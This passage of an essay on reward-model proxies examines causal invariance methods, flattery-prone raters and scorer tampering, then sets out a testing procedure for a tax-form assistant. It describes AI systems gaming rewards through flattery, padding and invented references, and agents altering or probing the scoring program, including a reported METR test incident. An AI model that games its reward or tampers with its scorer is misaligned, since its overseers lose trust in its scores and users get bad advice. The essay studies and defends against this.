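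Srivastava and colleagues accept that a language model's edits can also be fat-hand interventions, which change irrelevant attributes along with the intended one. But their theoretical guarantee assumes that causes of quality never affect irrelevant attributes, so it doesn't cover an edit for clarity that adds length.

### When the raters or the scorer are the problem

If people enjoy flattery, it is a real cause of their choices, so a perfect causal model of those choices would reward it. Testing the model with new labellers wouldn't reveal the problem if they like flattery too. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the link between good attributes and reward would stay the same with a different labeller. This requirement is sensible, but a weakness that all labellers share would also meet it. Preferences are a proxy, and only evidence from outside them, such as whether the advice worked,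 can show where they go wrong.

Loan applicants who fake their data usually don't try to tamper with the lender's scoring process. A capable AI system might instead change what raters see, find the stored answers or alter the program that calculates the score. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that carried out an attack during a test, seemingly mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

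Invariance training offers little protection against score tampering. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that invariant risk minimization, a form of invariance training, relies on misleading correlations varying between training environments. If the scorer worked properly in all of them, every high score came from the answer, and nothing in the data separates a good answer from a tampered score. Adding simulated tampering to the training data would cover only the kinds the designers had thought of.

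### A procedure for designers

Suppose a company is training an assistant to help people fill in tax forms, using a reward model based on users' preferences. The designers could proceed as follows:

1. Name the target. It might be that people submit correct forms without spending more time on them. "Helpful answers" is too vague to check, and user satisfaction is a proxy.

2. List the interventions the system can make. It can write longer, sound more certain, flatter the user or invent a reference to the tax code. It can also discourage difficult questions, so that users with complicated taxes give up and never rate it. If it can run programs, the list should include reading or changing the files that hold its scores.

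3. Test the proxy under each of them. The designers can add padding or false certainty to answers and check that the score doesn't rise, then introduce an error in the tax advice and check that it falls. Where a language model writes the edits, it should rewrite both versions, so that its style doesn't give one of them away. The designers should also run a short round of optimization from two different starting models and record which attributes change, including those they didn't expect to matter.

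4. Optimize only within what was tested. If the trials covered choosing the best of 64 answers, they don't justify a long training run that moves the answers much further. The designers can extend training in stages and repeat the third step after each one. Some interventions are too dangerous or too varied to test, such as tampering with the scorer, so the designers should block them by keeping the scorer out of the system's reach.

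5. Keep an independent measure of the target. Tax advisers could check a random sample of completed forms, including those of people who stopped using the assistant, without seeing the reward model's scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct forms from 90% to 85%, they would need to check about 690 forms from each version of the assistant. If the designers keep choosing whichever version does best on these checks, the checks become another proxy, so the final version needs a fresh sample that played no part in the choice.
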